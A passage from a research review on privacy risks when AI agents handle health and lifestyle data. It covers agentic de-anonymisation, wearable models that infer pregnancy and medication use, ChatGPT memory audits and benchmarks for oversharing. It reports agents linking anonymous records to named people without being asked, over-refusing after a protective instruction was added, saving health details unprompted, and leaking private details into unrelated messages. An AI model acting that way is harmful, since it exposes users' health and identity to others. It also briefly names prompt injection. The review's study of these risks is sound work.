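Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if it named the same person in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. None of these groups had the participants' real names, so they could not be certain of their matches or count the people they missed.

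To get reliable figures, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best models named 47–48% of them. Many of these people were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, whose work is easy to find online. The real interviews came from a wider range of workers, which may partly explain their lower rate of 3.4%, though the strict counting rule and a smaller model also reduced it. Even among people with public careers, the models gave confident, correct answers for an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, because a research topic and an employer often point to one professor, while a whole cast shares a film credit.

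Masking names and other listed identifiers helped only a little, cutting average success from 75% to 62% on 143 synthetic interviews that at least one model had previously identified. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role alongside a project and its dates.

### Weak clues in two tables

An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces InferLink, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with customer or staff identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to identify that person, and each table has four more attributes of its own.

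The researchers made 60 pairs of tables and gave each model three kinds of request. The first was an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked it to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. The researchers then repeated the test after instructing the agent not to de-anonymise the data or use shared attributes to match records. They also instructed it to refuse requests to find an individual and to offer group statistics instead.

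The table shows how often the agent linked the right person, and its score for completing the task, before and after the instruction.

| Request | Model | Linked, before | Linked, after | Task score, before | Task score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
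| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73% | 63% |
| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Find a particular customer | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |

The results for ordinary analysis are the most worrying for a company that handles health data in good faith. An analyst who asks an agent to compare a named staff list with an anonymous wellness survey could learn a respondent's identity without wanting to. Before the instruction was added, Claude 4.5 made such a link in about three out of four cases.

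The agents' failures to link people included both errors and refusals. o4-mini often missed the shared clues or chose the wrong person. GPT-5 sometimes refused, most often when the request combined a particular customer with places and times. It declined a quarter of those cases, and the researchers suspect this is because such requests look more like surveillance.

The tables are tiny, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether an agent will try to link people than of how well it would do so with a large dataset.

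### What an instruction can prevent

The instruction cut linkage to 7% or less in eight of the nine rows. For ordinary analysis, it lowered the task score by 5 to 10 percentage points, a moderate loss. Claude 4.5's fall from 99% to 45% was much larger. Ko and colleagues describe it as over-refusal, but the user in those cases had asked for a particular person's record, so some of the refusals followed the instruction.

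Wen and Li also tested an instruction, this time with agents that could search the web. It lowered average success on the 143 interviews from 75% to 22%, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting stopped naming anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick still named someone in 139 of the 143.

An agent may also have found a name that it withholds from its answer. In 37% of the cases where agents gave no name, the right one had appeared in their search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person in detail, sometimes including their employer and field of research. Anyone who can read the agent's search log, or who types that description into a search engine, may be able to identify the person.

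This kind of instruction protects against accidents more than attacks. A company can add it to the agents its own analysts use, but an attacker who writes the instructions will leave it out. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's monitoring. Two of the five best models in Wen and Li's test were open-weight. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block such attacks even on their own services, because summarising a profile or ranking search results looks like normal use.

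### Where a lifestyle record gives an agent something to search for

Of the records a health assistant might analyse, exercise routes are the most similar to data that researchers have tested. A run that starts and ends at the front door reveals a home address, and the Swiss experiment measured how often a home and a workplace lead to a name. It did not test running routes alone, which may not show where the person works. But real routes contain clues that the simulated trails lacked. Thees and colleagues expect that an attacker could compare real leisure stops with club membership lists or event pages, but they did not test this.

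The risk from meal notes depends on what people write. An agent can look up the name of a restaurant or a colleague, but an entry like "gluten-free oats" gives it nothing to search for. No experiment has measured how often food logs contain identifying details. The nearest evidence on how clues add up comes from Reddit users who discussed films in different forums. Lermen and colleagues could link 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Clues in years of meal notes could add up in a similar way, though a restaurant visit only helps if a public source also connects the person to that restaurant.

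Mood diaries can reveal a lot about a person and still be hard to trace to them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 synthetic chats from the profiles of people in a US health survey. From the text alone, a model could recover 33–41% of each profile, which covered 21 attributes such as age, occupation and region. These quasi-identifiers would help an attacker, but the researchers did not try to identify anyone. The scientists in Anthropic's interviews talked about work they had published, whereas a panic attack described in a diary has no public record, so an agent would have to rely on incidental details such as a named hospital or the date of a funeral.

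Conversations with an AI health assistant probably contain more of these details than a diary. Ko and colleagues point out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant may ask how the injury happened and learn when and where it occurred and during which sport. They gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names removed, and it identified one person. The conversations came from a group of at most 12 people, but the agent had to find the person on the open web.

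An AI provider has an easier way to identify people, because it already holds conversations under its users' names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could use those conversations to recognise the same people when they wrote anonymously. The study compared embeddings of the text, without using agents. The method linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right user for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of people in a general chat dataset. In both cases the researchers allowed it to wrongly accept up to 10% of strangers. Health questions are probably more like the general chats, though someone who asks about the same rare condition every week might be easier to recognise.

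### Bare numbers

Searching the web for "8,900 steps, resting heart rate 56" finds nothing useful, because hardly anyone publishes such figures under their own name. An agent with only the numeric columns of user 48213's week could use little except Sunday's 31,400 steps, which suggest a race but not which one.

Agents can still match numerical records to a person if someone supplies a copy with that person's name on it. Ko and colleagues tested this with the Netflix ratings by giving agents a pool of 1,000 unnamed users and a few of one user's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original hand-built method. Claude 4.5 found the right user 53% of the time, and its results varied a lot between samples. With eight ratings,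 both agents reached at least 97%.

This suggests that an employer with step counts linked to names could attempt the matching attacks described earlier without a statistician. The attempt might still fail, because step counts are less distinctive than film ratings and an agent cannot extract identifying information that the data do not contain.

It can, however, collect more information about a suspect. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a name and writes a dossier from public sources. On questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, it matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. It also occasionally found home addresses. The researchers did not compare the dossiers with health or fitness data, but a former partner or employer could. For example, if a dossier listed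 three races, they could look for spikes on the same dates in an unnamed step record.

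## Experiments that infer health conditions from daily records

An advertiser can use an inference about someone's health without knowing their name, so the accuracy of these inferences matters even when nobody can trace the records to a person. Apple and Google have both built models that infer health conditions from measures such as steps, heart rate and walking speed, and have published how accurately the models infer pregnancy, mental illness, medication use and smoking.

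The results vary widely by condition. Some of the accuracy comes from facts that predict health without any daily record, such as age, sex and weight. The record adds risk only to the extent that it lets a model infer more than anyone could guess without it.

### From a week of data to a prediction

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model for wearable data at Apple, using 15 million weeks of data from 161,855 volunteers in a heart study. The model uses 27 measures that an iPhone or Apple Watch calculates from sensor data, such as steps, resting heart rate, heart rate variability, walking speed and estimated fitness. Apps can read these measures from Apple Health if the user allows it, so the results apply more directly to AI health assistants than results from raw sensor readings.

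The software lays the week out as a table, with a row for each of the 168 hours and a column for each of the 27 measures. A typical week fills only 992 of the 4,536 cells. The software fills each gap with the average for all participants and adds 27 more columns that mark which values were missing. These gaps may show when someone took the watch off. A neural network then compresses the table into an embedding of 256 numbers.

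To predict a condition, the researchers take embeddings from people whose status they know and fit a weighted sum:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₅₆e₂₅₆ + b

Here e₁ to e₂₅₆ are the numbers in the embedding, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted so that people with the condition tend to score higher. Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold counts as a likely case. For lasting conditions, such as a past diagnosis of depression, the researchers first average each person's weekly embeddings.

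Training the network takes the most computation, but it happens only once. After that, detecting each new condition requires only some labelled examples and a calculation that an ordinary laptop can do. A company that keeps embeddings can therefore look later for a condition it had no interest in when it collected the data.

### Training that rewards recognising people

The network learns without any health labels. The software picks two weeks from each person in a batch, hides some of the hours, and adjusts the network so that weeks from the same person end up close together and weeks from different people end up far apart. For person i, it tries to minimise

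loss = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between person i's first week and person j's second week, and τ sets how strongly the loss penalises near misses. The loss is small when person i's own second week is easy to pick out from everyone else's. This is much the same task as a linkage attack, so the embeddings may carry identity as well as health. Erturk and colleagues did not test how often an embedding would match a person's other weeks. The loss also applies to a further transformation of the embedding, and the embedding itself may be less distinctive.

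*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Apple model, trained with the same approach on optical pulse recordings from about 141,000 participants in the same study. When the researchers plotted 20 recordings from each of 10 people, each person's recordings formed a cluster. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but another experiment is more informative. The researchers retrained the model with pairs made from two altered copies of one recording, so that it no longer had to recognise a person across recordings. Its average error in guessing age rose from 3.2 to 6.6 years, and its AUROC for sex fell from 0.993 to 0.870. Learning to recognise people may therefore be part of what makes these models accurate. If so, a company would find it hard to remove identity from the embeddings and keep them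 useful.

### What Apple's model infers

Erturk and colleagues tested the behavioural model on 57 tasks, using people whose data was not used in training. The table gives the AUROC for some of the most sensitive tasks. The "simple averages" column uses only the average and spread of each of the 27 measures, without a foundation model, plus age, sex and body mass index (BMI) in every row except the first. The last column adds embeddings from a pulse model.

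| Inference | Simple averages | Behavioural model | Behavioural model and pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.921 |
| Smoking | 0.777 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Antipsychotic medication | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| Diabetes, from a blood test | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.828 |
| Anxiety disorder, ever diagnosed | 0.754 | 0.785 | 0.822 |
| Opioid painkillers | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.820 |
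| Depression, ever diagnosed | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.799 |
| Recent respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.763 |

The middle column is closest to what the provider of an AI health assistant could do with data from a phone's health store. The results in the last column require the raw optical signal, which the watchmaker has but ordinary apps normally do not. Apple has not released the behavioural model because the participants' consent does not cover its release. But the simple averages require no special model and still reach 0.804 for pregnancy.

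The model also estimated age to within 3.67 years on average. Label leakage, where the input already carries information about the answer, may partly explain the age and sex results, because some of the 27 measures come from formulas that use the wearer's age and sex, as Erturk and colleagues acknowledge. But leakage cannot explain them fully, because the pulse model uses the optical signal without those formulas, and on its own it reached 0.997 for sex and estimated age to within 2.89 years. Deleting age and sex from a record therefore protects people less than it seems to, since anyone with a good enough model could infer them and use them to narrow down whose record it is.

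The paper's appendix lists antidepressants at 0.793 from behaviour, 0.794 from pulse and 0.800 from both, but the table seems to have the labels of three neighbouring rows in the wrong order. In the main text, Erturk and colleagues say that for antidepressants the pulse model excels and behaviour adds little. That description fits the row labelled anticoagulants (blood thinners), which lists 0.768 from behaviour, 0.856 from pulse and 0.866 from both. That row's margin of error is also too narrow for anticoagulants, which 4% of participants took, and about right for antidepressants, which 37% took. The 2023 pulse model scored 0.837 for antidepressants, which is closer to 0.856 than to 0.794. Some antidepressants change the heart's rhythm, which may be why pulse data predicts their use so well.

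### Pregnancy

The pregnancy result is based on 430 pregnancies in 385 participants, compared with 24,225 women under 50. The test group contained about a fifth of all participants, so it would have included roughly 77 of the 385.

The researchers counted every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it as positive. By the last months, a pregnancy is usually visible and changes how a person walks. The overall figure therefore does not show whether the model could detect a pregnancy in its first weeks, before the woman has told anyone. All 430 pregnancies ended in a birth, so the experiment also did not test whether the model could detect pregnancies that end in miscarriage or abortion, where exposure could do the most damage.

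The combined model's accuracy was 0.926 for White participants, 0.841 for Hispanic participants, 0.737 for Asian participants and 0.713 for Black participants. The figure for Black participants is very uncertain because it is based on about 50 pregnant weeks. One full pregnancy and the month after it provide about 43, so those weeks may have come from only two or three women. The infection test had far more data and also showed a gap, with 0.762 for White participants and 0.633 for Black participants.

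### Google's larger model

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model that Google trained on data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. These users had agreed that Google could use their de-identified data for research and product development. The model reads 34 measures for every minute of a day, including heart rate, movement, skin temperature and sleep stages. It learns by filling in hidden parts of a day's data, so its training does not explicitly reward recognising people.

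The researchers tested it on data from three US studies with 13,985 participants in total, who had answered questionnaires and in some cases given blood. They averaged each person's embeddings over all their days, reduced the result to 50 numbers and fitted a simple classifier for each condition. They also fitted classifiers that used only demographics (age, sex, BMI and race). The table compares the two kinds of classifier by AUROC for some of the 35 tasks.

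| Inference | People | Share with the trait | Demographics alone | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently working | 5,950 | 81% | 0.637 | 0.912 |
| Smoking | 1,500 | 8% | 0.629 | 0.870 |
| Medication for depression or anxiety | 8,034 | 11% | 0.594 | 0.819 |
| On Medicaid | 5,940 | 12% | 0.589 | 0.814 |
| Disability | 5,737 | 17% | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| Depression score of 10 or more | 4,241 | 29% | 0.653 | 0.726 |
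| Depression or anxiety diagnosis | 10,615 | 22% | 0.626 | 0.717 |
| Anxiety score of 10 or more | 4,267 | 24% | 0.641 | 0.698 |
| Pre-diabetes, from a blood test | 778 | 11% | 0.731 | 0.704 |

Compared with predictions from demographics alone, the largest gains are for employment, smoking, psychiatric medication and Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A lender or landlord might pay to learn someone's employment or Medicaid status, though neither is a health condition. Someone who refuses to tell a lender whether they have a job could still reveal it through records of when they get up and walk around.

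Wearable data was slightly worse than demographics alone at predicting pre-diabetes, high blood fats and several scores for the risk of heart disease. Doctors calculate the heart scores partly from age and sex, which gives demographics an advantage. SensorFM beat demographics on 24 of the 30 tasks where the comparison made sense.

Larger models trained on more data were better at nearly every inference. Between the smallest and largest versions of SensorFM, the AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.870 for smoking and from 0.763 to 0.912 for employment. Narayanswamy and colleagues see no sign yet that the gains are levelling off. Lifestyle records that people shared years ago may therefore reveal more about them now than anyone could have inferred at the time.

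Building the classifiers is also getting easier. The researchers had language-model agents write and improve the code for each task, using more than 30,000 runs on ordinary processors. The agents' classifiers scored higher than the simple ones on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. A company would still need the embeddings and data from a few hundred or thousand people whose conditions are known, but it might not need a machine-learning specialist.

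### Withholding one kind of data

Users can choose which categories of data an app may read, but a model can partly reconstruct a category they withhold. Apple's behavioural model received no sleep records, yet in a test with about 35,000 users who tracked their sleep, its embeddings accounted for 59% of the variation in how long people slept on average each week. Hours without steps and a lower heart rate show roughly when someone is in bed, so a user who shares steps and heart rate but not sleep probably still reveals much of their sleep pattern.

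SensorFM can fill in missing signals. When the researchers hid 12 of 26 signals, its estimates had about a sixth as much error as filling in the average. They chose the hidden signals at random, so some came from the same sensor as signals that weren't hidden. If a user turned off a whole sensor, the model would have fewer related signals to use.

### Mood, medication, alcohol and drugs

These models are better at inferring which pills people take than how they feel. In *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for wearable foundation models, the best correlations with people's own ratings ranged from 0.16 for feeling depressed to 0.27 for satisfaction with life, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. SensorFM did better on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, with a correlation of 0.45. But its average error was 3.9 points, and the average participant scored only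 7.1. The researchers set the cutoff for depression at 10, so errors of that size would misclassify many people who score within a few points of it.

A medication can be easier to detect than depression because it may act on the body every day, whereas two people with the same depression score can behave differently. One may sleep for eleven hours and the other for four. Taking an antidepressant also suggests that a person has seen a doctor about their mental health, although doctors prescribe some of these drugs for pain or poor sleep too.

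Abbaspourazad and colleagues tried to distinguish people who drank alcohol at least two or three times a week from those who drank less or not at all. Among 16,236 people, their pulse model scored 0.730, compared with 0.623 from demographics and heart rate. The test was not designed to detect addiction, and someone who drank a glass of wine with dinner three times a week counted as an active user. None of Apple's or Google's tests covered illegal drugs. The closest test, which scored 0.820, was for self-reported use of opioid painkillers such as codeine and oxycodone.

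Neither company's tests covered bipolar episodes. A manic episode can bring several days of little sleep and constant movement, so a wearable might well detect it, but these studies don't show how often it would or how often a busy week would produce the same pattern. Doctors prescribe some antipsychotics for bipolar disorder, and Apple's behavioural model scored 0.821 for antipsychotic use. Simple averages and demographics scored 0.795, so the model added little.

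Food logs are a larger gap in the evidence. Google's sleep study asked participants each evening what they had eaten, but SensorFM used only the sensor data. A written food log may not need a specially trained model, because a general language model can interpret the words. If someone stops logging wine, coffee and sushi in the same week, an assistant might guess that they are pregnant. A month with no food logged in daylight suggests that the person is Muslim and fasting for Ramadan. Both patterns could have other explanations, such as a new diet or a run of night shifts, and Apple's and Google's experiments give no error rate for either guess.

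Apple and Google tested their models only on people similar to those whose data trained the classifiers. Apple's test and training participants came from the same study, which was 79% White and 36% female, and all used Apple devices. Google trained SensorFM on users around the world, but fitted and tested the classifiers within the same US studies of Fitbit users. Both companies' researchers caution that their models may be less accurate on other devices. A company that bought records from several brands of device would probably get lower accuracy than reported.

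### What a score of 0.921 means for 10,000 women

An AUROC of 0.921 means that a randomly chosen pregnant week scores above a randomly chosen non-pregnant one 92% of the time. The share of flagged people who are actually pregnant is a different figure, and it depends heavily on how common pregnancy is.

Suppose that 10,000 women under 50 use an app and that 2% of them, or 200, are pregnant. Assume also that the scores of the pregnant and the non-pregnant users each follow a bell curve of the same width. The AUROC then determines the distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations:

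AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For 0.921, d is about 2.0. A threshold halfway between the averages is one standard deviation from each. It catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the pregnant users, which is the test's sensitivity, and correctly clears 84% of the others, which is its specificity. The share of flagged users who are pregnant is

(prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

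The company can also set a stricter threshold that correctly classifies 99% of non-pregnant users. Under the same assumptions, this threshold identifies only 37% of pregnant users.

| Threshold | Pregnant and flagged | Not pregnant but flagged | Share of flagged users who are pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% sensitivity, 84% specificity | 168 | 1,568 | 10% |
| 37% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 74 | 98 | 43% |

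Both thresholds are poor for diagnosis. At the first, nine out of ten flagged women are not pregnant. At the second, more than half of the flagged women are still not pregnant, and the model misses 126 of the 200 pregnancies. A doctor would not tell a patient she was pregnant on that basis when a cheap urine test is far more reliable.

An advertiser can tolerate many false positives. To reach 74 pregnant women, it would have to show its advertisement to about 3,700 randomly chosen users, but to only 172 users selected with the stricter threshold. That would save most of the cost, and the advertiser would lose very little by including the 98 women who aren't pregnant. The behavioural model alone, at 0.864, would still produce a list on which about 31% were pregnant.

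A company that also has shopping or search data can identify pregnancies using a model that is not accurate enough by itself. Suppose a shop first narrows the group to customers who have bought prenatal vitamins, and one in five of them is pregnant. At the same strict threshold, 90% of the customers the model flags will be pregnant.

Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. With a 1% error rate each week and independent errors, a woman who is never pregnant would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same women, such as those whose heart rate or walking speed resembles that of pregnant users. But more weeks of data can also help the company if it waits for a steady change and ignores single high scores.

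These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption. Two models with the same AUROC can differ greatly at strict thresholds, so the true share could be well above or below 43%.

When a condition is common, even a less accurate model's flags are mostly correct. In Apple's sample, where 37% of people took antidepressants, an AUROC of 0.866 and the halfway threshold would make about 68% of the flags correct. But the company learns less from each flag, which raises the probability that someone takes antidepressants from 37% to 68%, slightly less than double. The strict pregnancy flag raises the probability of pregnancy from 2% to 43%, more than twentyfold.

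### Harm to people whom the model gets wrong

The strict threshold wrongly flags 98 women as pregnant, an error that may harm them but costs the advertiser almost nothing. Some would merely find an advertisement for prams odd, but it could be painful for someone who has just had a miscarriage or a failed round of fertility treatment. A teenager whose parents see it may have to convince them that she isn't pregnant.

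The consequences are worse when the inference affects a decision. An employer that quietly passes over all 172 flagged women for promotion discriminates against both the 98 and the 74. An insurer could charge a non-smoker more because their heart rate resembles a smoker's. None of these people disclosed anything, so they have no reason to suspect that a prediction exists. They may have a legal right to see or correct it, depending on where they live.

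Missed cases can also hurt people, particularly those who assume that no alert means nothing is wrong. At the halfway threshold, the model would miss 16% of pregnant users, and someone who relied on an app to detect pregnancy might keep drinking or taking an unsuitable medicine. Errors may also be more common for some groups than others, as the gap in Apple's infection results suggests. A mental-health classifier trained mostly on data from daytime workers might misclassify the schedule of a night worker such as user 48213 as a sign of depression.

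### Giving an assistant the predictions

Narayanswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of giving an AI health assistant predicted conditions. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, the demographics and average wearable readings of 31 real people and asked it to summarise each person's health. One version of the prompt also included SensorFM's predictions, such as high blood fats, a depression score and disturbed sleep. Another included the person's true results where they existed, and a third included no extra information.

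Four physicians rated every summary on five qualities, including relevance and potential for harm, without knowing how the researchers had produced it, for a total of 1,860 ratings. Summaries written with predicted conditions scored significantly higher than those written without extra information. Ratings did not differ significantly between summaries written with predicted conditions and those written with true ones (p = 0.396), and Narayanswamy and colleagues describe predicted and true conditions as comparable when an assistant uses them as context.

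The comparison is too weak to show that the versions were equally good. A study that finds no significant difference may be too small or too noisy to detect one. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the real gap was smaller. The ratings were also noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians' agreement was 0.42 for harm and about zero for whether a summary's reasoning was justifiable.

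The two versions also covered different topics. The predictions covered metabolic health, mental health and sleep, while the true results covered only metabolic health because the dataset had no answers about the other two for these people. A summary that discussed sleep and mood may have seemed more personal and relevant even if some of its predictions were wrong. The physicians could check statements about metabolism against blood results, but they had no data for checking a predicted depression score.

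The assistant's prompt in this test therefore included an estimate of depression for people whose files contained no answers about depression. If a commercial assistant worked the same way, it could include the estimate in a reply to a question about running, or save it to memory and treat it in a later conversation as something the user had said.

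## Tests of what assistants reveal from chats, memory and connected apps

An AI health assistant can disclose part of a lifestyle record without anyone breaking into a database. It may carry a health detail from its memory into an unrelated conversation. If several people share an account, one of them may see what another told the assistant. The assistant may share more than a task requires, such as telling a hotel about a guest's medication when booking a room. It may also follow malicious instructions hidden in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

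Two groups of researchers have examined what real people told ChatGPT and what it stored in memory. The tests of what assistants pass on to others mostly use invented people.

### What people told ChatGPT

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants, recruited through a crowdwork site, exported and donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, then read the user's side of each conversation. For each one, it picked the highest-risk category of health information and scored that risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

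The table shows how the conversations and memory entries with health information divided between the categories.

| Main health information | Risk score | Share of health conversations | Share of health memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or job, given as context | 2 | 40% | 62% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep or supplements | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 16% | 4% |
| Living conditions that affect health | 3 | 1% | 3% |
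| Named hospital, clinic or doctor | 4 | 9% | 6% |
| Stigmatised condition | 5 | 8% | 5% |
| Patient number or other direct identifier | 5 | 2% | 2% |

About 21% of conversations contained personal health information. Stigmatised conditions, which included mental illness, reproductive health, HIV and substance use, appeared in about 1.7%. Lifestyle details were the main disclosure in about 5%, but the share that mentioned them at all is probably higher, because a conversation about both depression and poor sleep, for example, counted only under stigmatised conditions.

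The score adds little to the category, because the rules give every stigmatised condition a 5 and every lifestyle habit a 2, whatever the details. It therefore doesn't estimate how easily someone could identify the user or what else the information might reveal. A year of sleep and exercise notes would score 2, although Google's model can infer psychiatric medication from sleep and movement data.

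### What memory kept

The researchers also found 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the participants. The model labelled 41% of them as health disclosures, about twice the share for conversations. But most of these labels were for age, gender or occupation, as in an entry, rewritten by the researchers with fake details, about a 74-year-old grandfather who looks after a toddler. Without the category for age, gender and occupation, the shares are much closer, at about 16% of memory entries and 13% of conversations.

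The model's labels and scores also conflict. It labelled 2,899 entries as health disclosures, but it gave 5,760 entries a score of 1, which the rules reserve for text with no personal health data. At least 1,608 entries must therefore have received both that label and that score. The model also put 203 entries in the two categories that require a score of 5 but gave only 96 of them that score.

Zaman and Hoque's figures do not support their conclusion that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details. Conversations and memory entries received scores of 4 or 5 at the same rate, 3.6%. Stigmatised conditions made up a slightly smaller share of health memories than of health conversations. A better test would follow individual disclosures and check which ones ChatGPT saved.

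The study's examples show how saving a detail can change its meaning. Someone may ask once about a cough, and ChatGPT may save it as a persistent symptom. The study did not count how often this happened.

At least 95% of the entries were apparently saved without a request from the user, based on a search of the message before each one for phrases such as "remember this". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the same figure, 96%, for 2,050 entries from 80 participants, mostly in the US and Europe. About 35% of those participants had health information in memory, although, according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to save such details unless asked.

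Both studies examined an older kind of memory that stored separate entries. OpenAI has since made a summary the default form of memory, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find the entries in exported data. Outsiders may therefore struggle to repeat these audits.

### Whether the judge got it right

A model classified the 179,057 conversations, so they did not all have to be shown to human readers. Two researchers reviewed 200 of the classifications and found 94% correct. They could see the model's labels and explanations, which may have made them more inclined to agree. They also spread the sample across the seven health categories, so it provides little evidence of how often the model missed a disclosure.

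As with the pregnancy predictions, small error rates matter when a category is rare. If the model wrongly labelled as stigmatised 1% of some 140,000 conversations without health information, about 1,400 of the roughly 3,100 stigmatised cases would be false. In Dash and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled personal data in memories and agreed with human raters 74% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 88%.

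Zaman and Hoque also told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. This rule would count a nurse checking a dose, a student writing an essay, or a parent who didn't mention that a rash was their child's as describing their own health. In one of the paper's examples of a stigmatised disclosure, the user asks how long a flare-up lasts for "someone newly diagnosed with HIV". The user could be that person or a friend. The reviewers checked the labels against the same rules, so the 94% figure does not measure whether this assumption is correct.

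The study may also have missed some disclosures. Replacing names and places probably hid some hospitals and doctors, and the model did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa. The 21% is best read as a rough estimate of how often health comes up in a way that sounds personal.

An assistant could make the same mistake as the judge. If a parent asks about a teenager's antidepressants and the assistant records that the parent takes them, its memory will contain a false psychiatric history for the parent.

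### Contextual integrity

People often want to share health details, so counting those details in a chat log does not show whether anyone's privacy was violated. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as information flows that fit the norms of their setting. As *PrivacyFlow* (2026) summarises it, a flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes the information on).

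If user 48213 asks the assistant to send a month of bedtimes to a sleep clinic, the flow of data is appropriate. Sending the same bedtimes to a life insurer is not, even though only the recipient has changed. If the clinic promised confidentiality and then sold the data, it would break the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the data was shared. The assistant still has to share some information, because it can't order a suitable dinner without mentioning the user's gluten-free diet.

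To turn the theory into a test, researchers must decide which details belong in which message. For two of the benchmarks below, they had a model judge each detail from three points of view: someone wary of most sharing, someone who accepts it when necessary, and someone comfortable with most of it. They kept only the details on which all three judgements matched. This leaves out many of the difficult cases, and people may still disagree with the labels. One human reviewer, for example, thought guests might want hotel staff to know some of their preferences.

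### Remembered details in the wrong message

For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented 10 people, each with about 147 remembered details covering health, money, relationships and other matters. They gave models all of a person's details and asked them to write messages to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a bank. In a loan application, one model told the bank that the applicant's weight had fallen from 102 to 85 kg.

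The researchers wrote about 46 tasks per person and generated five replies to each. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in even one message where it did not belong. GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of details, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked the least, at 14.8%, but left out more than half of the details the recipients needed.

Occasional slips add up on this measure. If a detail has probability p of appearing in any one unsuitable message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once in n messages is

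1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 2% chance of leaking a detail, the chance that it leaks within 40 messages is 55%. GPT-5's leak rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% only when the researchers ran every task five times. Someone who uses an assistant daily for years would give it far more opportunities to leak details.

Memory shared between people adds another risk. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, found that adding a shared memory store raised the rate of improper visibility from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory, the rate was 10.1%. The benchmark did not test a family using one login, where the assistant may not be able to identify who is typing.

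### Too much information between apps

Agents that work across apps read far more than they need to pass on. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks, giving them the contents of six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. On average, the agents leaked unsuitable information in 67.9% of cases. When asked to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12, including a vet appointment and other private errands.

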